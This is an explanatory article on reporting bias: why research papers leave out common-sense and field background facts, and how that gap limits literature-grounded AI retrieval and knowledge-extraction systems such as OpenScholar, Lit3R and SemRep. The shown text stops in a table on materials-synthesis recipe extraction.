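# Reporting bias in research literature: why papers rarely state common-sense facts, and what this does to AI systems that rely on them

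## What is reporting bias, and what do research papers leave unsaid?

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often people write about something and how common or true it is in the world. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, illustrated it with body parts, using the output of KNEXT, a program that converts sentences from news, books, Wikipedia and blogs into general statements about the world. KNEXT had generated 934,721 statements that a person may have eyes and 1,568 that a person may have a spleen. Nearly everyone has both, but these counts alone would suggest that eyes are about 600 times as common as spleens.

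Research papers have similar gaps. Their authors report what is new and leave out what they expect readers to know already, which colleagues in the same field fill in without noticing. AI systems now also search papers to answer questions, extract facts from them into databases and carry out the methods they describe. Unless these systems have another source for what the authors left out, they work without it.

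### One term, several meanings

Gordon and Van Durme used "reporting bias" to mean the "potential discrepancy between reality and its description in text", and research on language processing still uses it that way. The usual example, which appears in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), is breathing. People do it all the time, but writers rarely mention it because readers don't need to be told. Google's teaching material on machine learning extends the definition to any dataset whose frequencies differ from those in the world. Its example is a book review website where readers who loved or hated a book post more often than indifferent readers, so a model trained on the site handles lukewarm reviews poorly.

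Image captions show reporting bias too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that people posting a photo are more likely to write "at the game today!" than to mention that 37 people are standing behind a field. They estimate that only about 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a web collection of captioned images, actually describe a spatial relation such as "left of".

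The term "reporting bias" has a different meaning in two other literatures. ASME's *Reporting Bias*, a glossary entry from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, lists both alongside the AI sense. In epidemiology, it means selective disclosure by the people under study, for instance about past illness, smoking or sex. Unlike a heavy smoker who admits to five cigarettes a day, a writer who never mentions spleens is leaving out something readers already know, with no wish to hide it.

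The remaining sense of reporting bias is the failure to publish some results, more commonly called publication bias or the file drawer problem. Journals and researchers favour positive or striking findings, and null results go unpublished. Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Ending publication bias*, cite surveys in which fewer than 2 in 100 articles on prognostic markers, or on animal models of stroke, report a null finding. They add that the problem varies between disciplines and that some critics think the concern about it goes further than the evidence supports. Psychology offers a cleaner comparison because some of its journals accept Registered Reports, studies they commit to publish before the results are known. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study that found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers and in 44% of 71 Registered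 Reports.

Publication bias has become a concern in AI for science. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that systems which generate and test hypotheses from the published record will inherit its surplus of successes. Chauhan estimates this surplus by subtracting the share of findings that hold up from the share that papers present as successful. For psychology, that gives 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from a single project that repeated 100 studies and the 0.92 is an assumption, so Chauhan acknowledges that the result is rough. Both Chauhan and Lee want researchers to publish their failures. This would not fill the gap Gordon and Van Durme described, because reports of failed trials would still leave out facts too obvious to mention, such as that the patients had spleens.

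### What the 2013 counts measured

Gordon and Van Durme took their main figures from a Google collection of word sequences from roughly a trillion words of web text, dating from about 2006. Next to each figure, they gave the number of times KNEXT had extracted a matching statement from its own sources. In the web sample, too, eyes appear far more often than spleens. Phrases such as "her eyes" or "my eye" occur 18,455,030 times, about 390 times as often as those for the spleen (47,216), and those for the gallbladder are rarer still (17,419).

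Actions and events give similar results.

| Expression | Occurrences in the web sample | Times KNEXT extracted a matching statement |
|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| inhaled | 984,613 | 5,617 |
| exhaled | 168,985 | 4,052 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

On the web, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", although everyone breathes and very few people murder. Mentions of being late outnumber mentions of being on time by about 15 to 1. "Inhaled" and "exhaled" are a useful check because every breath in goes with a breath out, so the true ratio must be close to one. Yet "inhaled" appears nearly six times as often as "exhaled". Some of that excess probably comes from inhaled smoke and medicines, which are more worth writing about than air.

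The counts in KNEXT's column are smaller than those in the web column, and their order also differs. "Breathed" appears more often than "murdered" in KNEXT's column, at least partly because the program discards any statement about murder that lacks a victim. The extraction software therefore adds its own distortion to the one already in the text.

Both columns are based on phrases that take a fact for granted, not on sentences that state it. The web search for spleens looked for phrases such as "his spleen" and "your spleen", and KNEXT generalises from similar wording. Gordon and Van Durme suggested using such indirect evidence more systematically. Plain statements that people have spleens must be much rarer than either figure suggests.

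They could compare the text with an official count only for crashes. They took the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 from the US Department of Transportation and counted how often phrases such as "car crash" or "plane accident" occur in the web sample. They then divided the number of mentions by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes, 2006 | Mentions in the web sample | Mentions per crash |
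|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.40 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

American figures show about one plane crash, counting any event that damaged the plane, for every 52,000 car crashes. The average plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as the average car crash, so a reader who judged frequency by mentions would conclude that planes crash about a third as often as cars.

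Dividing mentions by crashes is crude, because the text comes from the whole world and had accumulated over years, while the crash counts are American and cover twelve months. The 0.40 does not mean that four car crashes in ten get a write-up, since many of the phrases will come from insurers, lawyers and novelists who have no particular crash in mind. The ratio between the two rows is more reliable than either row, though it too depends on the very small number 83. If the web's plane-crash phrases reflected a hundred times as many real crashes, and the car figure stayed the same, planes would still get about 73 mentions per crash, some 180 times the figure for cars.

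Raw phrase counts also include irrelevant matches. Kamath and colleagues checked for these in image captions by reading a sample of 100 matches for each kind of word. Words for counting appeared in 8.8% of LAION-2B captions, but they estimated that only 1.7% of captions counted something visible in the picture. Gordon and Van Durme report no such check, so small differences in their tables are weak evidence. An error as large as the one Kamath and colleagues found could erase the gap between "murdered" and "breathed", but not the one between planes and cars.

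These data don't show how large reporting bias is in general, and Gordon and Van Durme did not try to estimate it. An estimate would require comparing how often a wide range of events and properties occur in the world with how often they appear in text, and the real-world figures seldom exist. Governments count crashes because people die in them, but no agency counts hugs or on-time arrivals at dinner. Gordon and Van Durme also chose their examples to show that the distortion exists, so the examples are not a representative sample of all facts.

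Web pages are also a poor proxy for research papers. Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to vary by genre. A haematology journal no doubt mentions the spleen far more often than a newspaper does, but its papers hardly ever state that people have one.

### Three kinds of unsaid knowledge

A common-sense fact is one that a writer can expect almost any adult to know. For example, a report on a drug trial gives the dose, the number of patients and the number who died. It does not state that the patients who died in the third week took no tablets in the fourth, although anyone calculating the average intake per patient has to know this. Gordon and Van Durme list other facts that people need in order to understand almost any text, but that texts almost never state: a solid object keeps its shape over time, nothing can be in two places at once, and someone who goes somewhere ends up in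 a different location.

Field background knowledge is what specialists expect one another to know. Biologists who grow mammalian cells normally keep them at 37°C, in air with 5% carbon dioxide. *Toward Best Practices for Controlling Mammalian Cell Culture Environments* (Klein, Steckbauer and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier survey of 688 papers from 2014 to 2019, in which only 42% gave the incubator's temperature and carbon dioxide settings, though most named the manufacturer of the growth medium. Klein and colleagues attribute the missing temperatures to an unspoken assumption that everyone uses 37°C, but note that a number of studies used a different temperature. When a paper gives no temperature, the cells were therefore probably kept at 37°C, but readers can't confirm this from the paper.

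These 688 papers are research writing, so they are better evidence about it than the trillion words of web text. But they cover one technique in one field, and the survey looked at settings the experimenters chose. It did not measure how often papers state general facts about the world.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners use but do not, or cannot easily, put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear case around 1970, while following physicists who were trying to copy a new device, the TEA laser (a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure). Collins (1974) used the case in *The TEA Set* to study how scientists pass on skills, and described it again in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The journals contained good information on how to build the laser, but nobody got one to work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one. Those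 who relied on the articles built devices that looked like lasers but did not lase.

Anyone building the laser from its circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning that it resists rapid changes in current, so the laser could not fire. The diagram correctly showed which parts to connect but left out how far apart to put them. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the capacitor in a metal frame close to the electrode, and they built the same frame, whether or not they understood why it mattered.

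Which of these kinds a fact belongs to depends on the reader and can change over time. A cell biologist hardly needs to be told 37°C, while a physicist reading the same paper would have to look it up. The length of the laser's lead was tacit in 1970 and became an ordinary written fact as soon as someone explained it. Common sense has no clear boundary either. For *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), crowd workers classified 4,407 statements by type, and the examples range from "Ants are smaller than Elephants" to "Strict gun laws save lives", which many adults dispute. The spleen is also a borderline case, since many people who would agree that they have one could not say what it does.

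Authors decide what to leave out of a paper by imagining a reader, usually a colleague, and omitting what that reader already knows. An AI system can fill in the omissions only to the extent that it has the same background knowledge.

### How an AI system answers from papers

A literature-grounded system is an AI system that bases its answers or actions on research papers. Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds documents and a language model writes its answer from them. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one in enough detail to follow it from end to end. *Nature* later accepted the work, and according to *Now in Nature* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), it led to the report writer in Asta, the institute's research assistant.

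OpenScholar starts with a collection of 45 million open-access papers. Software has split them into about 234 million passages of 250 words, each with its paper's title attached. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.

The system converts each question into numbers in the same way and fetches the 100 passages whose numbers are closest. It also searches the Semantic Scholar database by keyword, taking the ten most cited papers for each keyword, and searches academic websites. A second model then takes the question and each candidate passage together and scores the passage's relevance. The system keeps at most three passages from any one paper and gives some preference to often-cited papers.

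The language model then drafts an answer with citations to particular passages. It writes up to three comments on its own draft, such as a remark that results of some type are missing, and revises the draft in response. If addressing a comment requires more material, the system searches again before the revision. Finally, the model checks that each claim that needs support has a citation and adds any that are missing.

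Asai and colleagues condense the basic scheme into one line:

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

Here x is the question, D the collection, R the search, G the language model, y the answer and C the set of citations. R returns only passages that exist in D, so it cannot find a fact that no author wrote down. OpenScholar's web search widens D somewhat, but only with more papers. G can still add an unwritten fact to the answer from model memory, which is what a language model can state from its training alone, but then there is no passage to cite in C.

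Some systems process papers before anyone asks a question. They use knowledge extraction, which automatically turns text into structured facts, usually triples of subject, relation and object, such as (spleen, part of, human body). A database of these triples is a knowledge graph, which can be drawn as things joined by labelled links. The system then uses the graph to answer questions and cites the papers as sources for the triples. KNEXT is an earlier example of this approach. The limit on D applies here too, but during extraction, because the program can only make triples from what the text states or implies.

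Most of the extra work in newer designs goes into the search. *Lit3R* (Ise, Kumagai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a public competition in answering questions from 27,487 recent papers on machine learning and neighbouring fields. A language model splits the question into four narrower queries. After each round of searching, the model checks whether the best 20 papers contain enough evidence. If they don't, it identifies what is missing and writes new queries, for at most three rounds. The system then adds papers that resemble the best hits or share references with them, since questions often mention one paper in a line of work but not the related ones. On practice questions that needed several papers, this step raised the share of required papers that appeared in the top 50 candidates from 65% to 94%. Finally, the model reads the 50 papers one at a time and combines its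 findings.

On the competition's 71 test questions, Lit3R scored 0.992 out of 1 for identifying the right papers and 0.737 for pointing to the exact evidence inside them. Every question had at least one paper containing the evidence for its answer, so Lit3R's check for sufficient evidence always had something to find. If asked for a fact that every author in the collection took for granted, Lit3R would presumably search three times, report each time that something was missing, and then read the 50 papers that matched best.

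## Why do authors leave well-known facts out of papers?

The most general explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice and covers all communication, not just research papers. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that people in conversation normally cooperate, and that each expects the other to contribute what the exchange requires at that moment. Two of his maxims under this principle concern quantity: "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required". Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

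How much a speaker needs to say depends on what the listener already knows. Gordon and Van Durme used this to explain reporting bias. Speakers and listeners share general knowledge of the world, so a speaker can leave out anything the listener knows or can work out. By the second maxim, a haematology paper should not state that patients have spleens.

Grice had doubts about his maxim against giving more information than needed, since extra information might only waste time. One argument for keeping the maxim was that extra information can mislead, because listeners assume the speaker had a reason for including it. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The last remark is true and unsurprising, but it suggests that the friend is easily tempted or has treacherous colleagues.

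In experiments reported in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) found that when a text mentions something highly predictable, readers may infer something extra that explains why it was mentioned. For instance, a reader who learns that Lisa went swimming and brought her swimsuit may conclude that she usually forgets it. The experimenters measured these inferences by asking readers how typical the behaviour was of the person. A follow-up, *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, points out that these ratings are indirect, because readers were not asked what they inferred.

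If papers work the same way, a trial report that said its patients had spleens would make doctors wonder which other patients had lost theirs. Authors would then have a reason to leave out the obvious even with unlimited space. This extrapolates from everyday events to scientific prose. The maxim also describes only a tendency, since Kravtchenko and Demberg note that redundant remarks are quite common in natural dialogue.

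### What people choose to report

Gordon and Van Durme added that people also feel pressure to be interesting. In their web sample, "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. They proposed five hypotheses about what people report. The everyday examples below are theirs, and the research examples show what each hypothesis would mean for a paper.

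| Hypothesis | Everyday example | Research example |
|---|---|---|
| The more expected a fact is, the less likely people are to make it their main point. | People mention a man with one leg, but not a man with two. | Geneticists name the one gene their mice lack, not the thousands the mice have. |
| People report what they value, even if it is unsurprising. | News of a forest fire covers the people hurt and the homes lost, but not the chipmunks. | Doctors report that nobody died in a trial of a skin cream. |
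| People skip trivial facts, even unusual ones. | Nobody reports a scratch on someone's left arm. | A laboratory may own a bright orange centrifuge without ever mentioning the colour. |
| Reporting bias varies by genre. | Sports pages cover sport far more than crime. | Case reports, which describe single patients, give rare drug reactions more room than ordinary ones. |
| Some basic knowledge never gets stated. | People can't walk through walls. | Biologists who weigh 40 rats twice do not explain that each rat is still the same animal the second time. |

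Gordon and Van Durme gave examples for these hypotheses but did not test them. The first two can also conflict. Brown hair is so common that the first hypothesis implies people wouldn't mention it, yet "brown hair" occurs 594,997 times in the web sample and "red hair" 382,989 times. Red hair still gets far more mentions than its share of the population would suggest, so expectations do have some effect on what people mention. But the hypotheses don't let us predict whether a common fact matters enough for people to mention it.

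When one reported fact usually implies another, writers tend to leave out the second unless the case is an exception. Someone who describes a person as a Canadian citizen seldom adds that the person was born in Canada, but would probably write "an Egyptian-born Canadian" of someone born in Egypt. Similarly, authors who report that their patients have type 1 diabetes have little reason to add that the patients take insulin, but would probably mention a patient who did not. A reader can therefore take the omission as evidence of the usual case, though an author may have forgotten to mention an exception.

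The fifth hypothesis is a practical problem for anyone who wants to record a complete argument. *Symposium* (2026) describes a format in which AI agents doing scientific research publish their arguments, including assumptions for which they offer no evidence. Its designers accept that nobody could list every assumption, since a claim may rest on an enormous number, from the nature of reality to facts the author believes the community shares. They suggest that authors declare an assumption if the argument depends on it and others might contest it. The assumptions that meet this test change as evidence accumulates.

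### How a finding stops being stated

Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar followed this change in a laboratory that studied brain hormones in the 1970s. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), they sorted the statements they found there into five types by how settled each appeared to be.

| Type | Form | Example | Where it usually appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculation | Someone has suggested that a brain region in goldfish holds back a particular hormone. | At the end of papers and in private talk |
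| 2 | A claim with a comment on the evidence for it | Much evidence supports the idea that the brain controls the pituitary gland. | In the laboratory's papers and drafts |
| 3 | A claim credited to a source or to general opinion | Researchers generally assume that certain nerve cells make oxytocin. | In reviews |
| 4 | A plain assertion | Ribosomal proteins start binding to pre-RNA soon after transcription begins. | In textbooks |
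| 5 | A fact taken for granted | Everyone knows what a grid test is. | Rarely anywhere, even in conversation |

The scientists stated type 5 facts mainly for newcomers. In one discussion, a researcher argued that rats in "the grid test" did not behave as if they were on neuroleptics, a class of drugs for psychosis. A scientist from another field asked what a grid test was. Taken aback, the researcher explained in a textbook tone that an untreated rat placed on a vertical wire mesh climbs down, while a rat on neuroleptics stays where it is, and then returned to the argument. Newcomers who knew less needed more basic explanations, and colleagues considered it socially inept to keep asking about things everybody knew.

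A challenge could also bring out an unstated assumption. When one scientist described an experiment that appeared to block a hormone, a colleague objected that the effect might come from melatonin, which inhibits the same hormone. Nobody had mentioned the assumption that melatonin was not involved until the objection made it an open question.

Latour and Woolgar thought that almost everything the laboratory took for granted had probably been disputed in earlier papers. As each dispute was settled, papers dropped the qualifications, then the references, and finally the statement itself. The most secure facts in a field may therefore be the hardest to find in its current papers, though many will still appear in older ones as contested claims. Common-sense facts, such as that a rat is the same animal from one day to the next, mostly don't appear even there, because scientists never had to argue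 over them.

Most of the laboratory's output was for readers who needed little explanation. Of the items its members produced between 1970 and 1976, 55% were highly specialised articles for a small group of insiders, 13% were reviews for colleagues in the same specialty, 27% were for scientists outside it and 5% were for lay readers. These figures come from one laboratory, and Latour and Woolgar warned against reading the types too mechanically. Adding a reference can make a statement look better supported, but it can also remind readers that the claim is only somebody's finding.

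### Uncited facts and unstated facts

The sociologist Robert Merton described one step of this process, the loss of the reference, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988). He called it "obliteration by incorporation", in which ideas, methods or findings lose their sources once they become an anonymous part of accepted knowledge. Merton did not regard this as a breach of the duty to credit others, because knowledgeable colleagues can still tell whose idea it was. According to Calhoun's *Robert K. Merton* (2010), many of Merton's own contributions also became everyday practice in sociology without continuing attribution.

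Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*, measured how often this happens in physics. They searched the full text of about a million papers and collected the phrases that authors use when citing each earlier work. A statistical model then grouped the phrases and cited works into topics. They treated a phrase as a topic's catchphrase if it belonged to that topic with a probability above 95%. For example, "quantum discord", a measure of quantum correlation, fell into the same topic in 1,916 of 1,919 occurrences. They counted any work that accounted for more than 5% of a topic's occurrences as one of its founding papers.

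They then looked for hidden citations, their term for papers that use a catchphrase without citing any of the topic's founding papers. Across 343 physics topics, a founding paper had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, the idea that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8. As a check, specialists in two areas of physics chose the founding papers for ten random topics each, and the algorithm identified nine out of ten of the papers they chose. The figures for single papers are less certain, because the method assigns credit to a whole topic and then divides it among the founding papers.

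The chance that a paper using the catchphrase also cites a founding paper falls by about 20% over 20 years. The more papers mention a topic, the less likely each one is to cite its origin (correlation −0.611). The number of citations a topic has is almost uncorrelated with this chance (0.016). Part of the negative correlation may arise because the chance of citing is calculated by dividing the number of citing papers by the number of mentions. But Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in four journals, and they also found hidden citations in computer science, biology and *Nature*.

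Readers can often recover the missing source through other citations. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, about 60% of the hidden citations came from papers that cited another work, such as a review, that cited a founding paper. Searching for the catchphrase that now identifies the idea is less reliable. It appears in neither the title nor the abstract of 78.8% of the founding papers, usually because the research community coined it later.

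Papers may also use a well-known idea without citing its source. McCain (2014), in *Assessing obliteration by incorporation in a full-text database*, searched the journal archive JSTOR for "bounded rationality", the economist Herbert Simon's term for decisions made with limited information and limited ability to calculate, and for "boundedly rational", and found 3,707 articles. In a 10% sample, an average of 33% of the articles that used the term in their main text did not cite Simon's work, and in economics journals the figure was around 40%. A search of database records would have missed over 90% of the articles, because the term appeared only in the full text. One advantage of splitting whole papers into passages, as OpenScholar does, is that an AI system can find articles it would miss by searching only titles, abstracts and keywords.

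McCain found no clear trend between 1992 and 2009, whereas Meng and colleagues found a steady decline. The difference may come from the choice of term. Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s, so any fall in citations could have happened before McCain's data begin.

Both studies measure facts and ideas that authors mention without citing, but neither measures facts that authors leave out completely, because both work by finding phrases in the text. The method of Meng and colleagues needs a phrase that refers to one discovery, and even "quantum mechanics" is too general for it. Their method also overcounts in one respect, because it includes papers that name an idea without explaining it. For example, a paper could use the term "quantum discord" many times without saying what it means.

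For a literature-grounded system, a fact stated without a reference is a much smaller problem than a fact left out. The system can still retrieve the passage that states the fact and cite that paper, even though the fact comes from elsewhere. If no paper states the fact, there is no passage to retrieve. The 0.98 shows that authors stop giving references once they expect readers to know where an idea comes from, but it is not an estimate of how much papers leave unsaid.

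Unstated knowledge would be harder to estimate. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) describes an indicator that identifies papers a work should have cited but did not. That indicator can draw on a finite list of earlier papers. A similar indicator for facts would need a list of everything the authors could have stated, and the fifth hypothesis suggests that list would be endless.

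### Length limits, novelty and expertise

Journals limit the space authors have. An editorial in *Nature* acknowledges that some methods sections are too short for authors to elaborate, and Meng and colleagues attribute some hidden citations to limits on the number of references. These limits probably lead authors to omit some background knowledge of their field and some details of their methods. They are unlikely to explain the missing common-sense facts, because authors given ten extra pages would add more experiments rather than state, for example, that solid objects persist.

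The demand for novelty is another plausible reason authors omit well-known facts, but this remains a conjecture because the evidence is indirect. Merton describes peer recognition as the basic reward in science. Scientists earn it by adding to the common stock of knowledge, so they gain none by restating what is already there. In the laboratory Latour and Woolgar studied, the scientists believed that only their insider reviews and specialised articles contained new information, and these made up two-thirds of the output. Textbook authors do not have this incentive to be novel, and they state settled facts plainly. But they also write for students, who need to be told more, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of novelty from that of the audience.

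People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, a tendency called the curse of knowledge. *Marketing Ideas* (Warren, Farmer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer in which teachers explained an electronic circuit to students. The students of teachers with advanced training made three times as many mistakes and took 50% longer than the students of teachers with less training. The experts left out steps that seemed too obvious to mention and gave abstract instructions such as "close the circuit", while students did better with "place the tip of the wire into the connector".

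Warren and colleagues looked for the same effect in academic writing. *Three ways to improve scholarly writing to get more citations* (2021), a summary from the American Marketing Association, describes one of their experiments, in which students wrote about their own research and about a colleague's. The students used more abstraction, technical language and passive voice when writing about their own. In another of the studies, 87% of the marketing professors who took part said they sometimes or often did not understand articles in their own research area.

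These studies measured how clearly people write, not which facts they leave out, and the academic ones covered a single discipline. But unclear writing often omits something. A passive sentence can leave out who did what, and a writer may use a term without defining it. *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* (2025) estimates that about 16% (±10 points) of software engineering abstracts contain an undefined term that makes an important sentence incomprehensible. One abstract reports that a model is "91.7% lucid and 72.2% laconic" without explaining either word.

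Authors who successfully follow Grice's maxim leave out only what their intended readers can supply, so the omission doesn't harm those readers. The curse of knowledge leads authors to misjudge their readers and leave out facts that even colleagues are missing. A paper can contain both kinds of omission, and a reader from outside the field can't easily tell them apart.

### What introductions cover

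Nearly all papers have an introduction that gives some background, but writing advice limits what authors put there. *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) recommends a separate background section if readers need information that is "non-trivial" or not widely known. The section should present the concepts, terms and tools on which the study depends, usually in less than two columns. Shorter material can go in the first paragraphs of the introduction. The advice therefore excludes common-sense facts and whatever the field considers widely known.

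Latour and Woolgar found a similar pattern when they analyzed a single paper from the laboratory. Its introduction cites four earlier articles by the same group on the structure of a hormone. The next three paragraphs describe the experimental set-up without references, because the language was so familiar to the expected readers. The paper's main result was that a synthetic version of the hormone blocks growth hormone in rats, just as the natural one does. Later papers cited the paper 62 times, and in 31 cases they simply used this result in their introductions as an established fact.

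Introductions supply some of the missing background, mostly facts that a field has recently accepted and still thinks worth a reference. Before a finding is accepted, authors have to defend it, and later they stop mentioning it. An introduction on hormones in rats will probably name the brain hormone that blocks growth hormone, but it won't explain what a hormone is or mention that rats have brains. Reviews for outsiders begin with more basic facts, though even their authors assume a reader with a scientific education.

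## What is distorted when facts are extracted from papers into databases?

A database built from papers lacks the facts that authors leave out. Extraction also changes the facts they do state, since it can drop their doubts and conditions. Many systems then rank the extracted facts by how often people wrote them.

### From a sentence to a triple

SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine, extracts triples from the abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. *Assigning factuality values to semantic relations extracted from biomedical research literature* (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and Rindflesch, 2017) gives the example of an abstract that calls for more research into whether "decreased VCAM-1 expression is responsible for the observed reduction in microalbuminuria". VCAM-1 is a protein found on the lining of blood vessels, and microalbuminuria is a small excess of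 another protein, albumin, in the urine.

SemRep first finds the entities by matching "VCAM-1" and "microalbuminuria" to entries in a large medical vocabulary, so that different names for the same thing get one identifier. It then identifies the relation, using rules that link particular words and constructions to a fixed list of relations. Here the word "reduction" triggers the relation DISRUPTS. The triple (VCAM-1, DISRUPTS, microalbuminuria) goes into a database, SemMedDB, which held more than 85 million triples by 2017. Users can then count how many papers support each triple.

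The authors posed a question, but the triple is an assertion. The more serious error is that the triple omits the word "decreased". If less VCAM-1 means less albumin in the urine, VCAM-1 makes the condition worse, but in the triple VCAM-1 disrupts the condition.

Unstated facts are lost when SemRep looks for relations in a sentence. Specialists know that microalbuminuria is an early sign of kidney damage, and that healthy kidneys keep almost all albumin in the blood. A sentence that leaves these facts out has no word or construction that could trigger a rule for either one, so SemRep creates no triple, and the database doesn't show that anything is missing. Another abstract may state them, but authors have less room for background in an abstract than anywhere else in a paper.

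Kilicoglu and colleagues checked 7,391 triples that SemRep had extracted from 500 abstracts, mostly on a few common disorders, and judged 72.1% correct. The source text presented 88.4% of the correct triples as fact and most of the rest as probable, possible or undecided. In 92 cases the text denied the relation. For example, a sentence reporting that the blood pressure drug losartan does not produce a cough became (losartan, CAUSES, coughing). SemRep treated all of the triples as facts, so the team wrote a program to label how certainly the source text stated each relation. It chose the right label for 94.5% of the test triples, compared with 89.9% for calling everything a fact.

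### Counting sources

Counting sources helps guard against such errors, because a program is less likely to misread fifty sentences in the same way than to misread one. In KNEXT's output, the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun appears 327 times and the reverse claim 126 times, so the true claim is the more frequent one. But counting also makes the evidence that people have eyes look hundreds of times stronger than the evidence that they have spleens.

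TextRunner, another early system, assigned each triple a probability based on the number of different sentences that contained it. *Open Information Extraction from the Web* (Banko, Cafarella and colleagues, 2007) reported over a million concrete facts and over 6.5 million abstract assertions among TextRunner's 11 million most probable triples. Gordon and Van Durme questioned what a probability means for an abstract assertion such as (executive, hired by, company). It could be the chance that some company once hired an executive, or the chance that companies generally hire executives.

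Doug Downey and colleagues' Urns model improved on raw counts by allowing for how often each type of phrase occurs. On the web, "countries such as Washington" had 31 hits and "throwable objects such as bean bags" had 3. Because people write about countries far more than about throwable objects, Urns should give the claim about bean bags the higher probability. However, it needs a fairly large sample for each relation, and much common-sense knowledge appears only a handful of times even in web-scale text. Its developers also designed it for specific facts, such as Einstein's year of birth, rather than general claims such as "people eat food".

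In *Open Knowledge Extraction through Compositional Language Processing*, Van Durme and Schubert had people assess extracted statements and concluded that a program could produce large amounts of general knowledge of reasonable quality from arbitrary sentences. How often a statement occurred was a poor guide to its quality. Gordon and Van Durme report an evaluation of 480 KNEXT statements in which people gave higher acceptability ratings to statements found at least twice than to those found once. Beyond two occurrences, the average rating stayed about the same. A plausible explanation is that a second occurrence rules out many one-off errors, while further occurrences mainly reflect how much people like to write about the subject.

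Database builders still discard statements that occur only once. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Edge, Doubt the Arrow*, used a language model to extract statements of cause and effect from 328,839 hospital discharge summaries, which are doctors' notes rather than papers. They found about 1.17 million distinct links, 96.4% of which occurred only once. They kept the 42,798 that occurred in at least two notes, because the rest were mostly garbled or overly specific phrases. This filter also removes any genuine link that appears in only one note.

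Higher counts did help a little in one of their checks, which compared the direction of cause and effect for links that also appeared in SemMedDB. The two sources agreed on 73.6% of links with at least one supporting paper, 76.1% with at least three and 79.3% with at least ten. Since both sources come from text, some of this agreement may reflect habits that doctors and researchers share.

### What a missing link means

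Most possible triples have no source, so a system needs a rule for handling them. Under the closed-world assumption, a triple missing from the database counts as false. This works for a railway timetable, where no entry for a 9:15 train means there is no 9:15 train. Under the open-world assumption, a missing triple counts as unknown.

Neither the closed-world nor the open-world rule recovers a fact that was too obvious to publish. If someone asks whether people have spleens and the database lacks that fact, it would answer "no" under the closed-world rule and "unknown" under the open-world rule. The open-world answer is safer, but under that rule the database can never answer "no" unless someone has stored a negative fact, such as that losartan does not cause coughing. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) covers several compromises. Builders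 can treat only some parts of a database as complete, estimate how much of a subject it covers, or store the negative facts that users are likely to care about. Treating a part as complete works better for lists with a known end, such as the chemical elements, than for everything known about kidneys.

Generalising from the contents of a database causes similar errors. Gordon and Van Durme quote Douglas Lenat, who led the hand-built knowledge base Cyc, as saying that Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous. The only people from earlier times that anyone had entered into Cyc were famous.

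Lan and colleagues had to decide how to treat links missing from SemMedDB, which contained causal evidence for only 30.4% of their candidate links. Patient records supported 2,047 links, meaning that the two conditions occurred in the same hospital stay more often than chance would predict. SemMedDB had 886 of these. Treating the other 1,161 as false would have discarded 57% of the supported links, so Lan and colleagues used the literature only to mark some links as more certain.

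### A database of recipes for materials

Between 2016 and 2019, Wenhao Sun helped to extract recipes for inorganic materials from papers while working in Gerbrand Ceder's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Computers could already predict which new materials should be stable, but not how to make them. The group hoped to train models on thousands of successful published recipes to suggest the ingredients, temperature and heating time for a new material. In *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, Sun and David (2024) examined the resulting datasets of 31,782 solid-state recipes, in which chemists grind powders together and heat them, and 35,675 recipes that use solutions. They concluded that models trained on these data would be of limited use for making new materials. Sun notes that others who built the datasets may not share this view.

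The software downloaded full papers from publishers, picked out the paragraphs that described a synthesis, identified the ingredients and the product, listed the operations, and combined these into a recipe with a balanced chemical reaction. The same compound can be an ingredient in one paper and the product in another, so the group replaced every compound with the same placeholder and trained a neural network to infer each compound's role from the rest of the sentence. Another program grouped words such as "calcined", "fired" and "baked", which all mean heating in an oven.

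| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers downloaded | 4,204,170 |
| Paragraphs in their experimental sections | 6,218,136 |
| Paragraphs on inorganic synthesis | 188,198 |
| Paragraphs on solid-state synthesis | 53,538 |
| Solid-state paragraphs that gave a balanced reaction | 15,144 |

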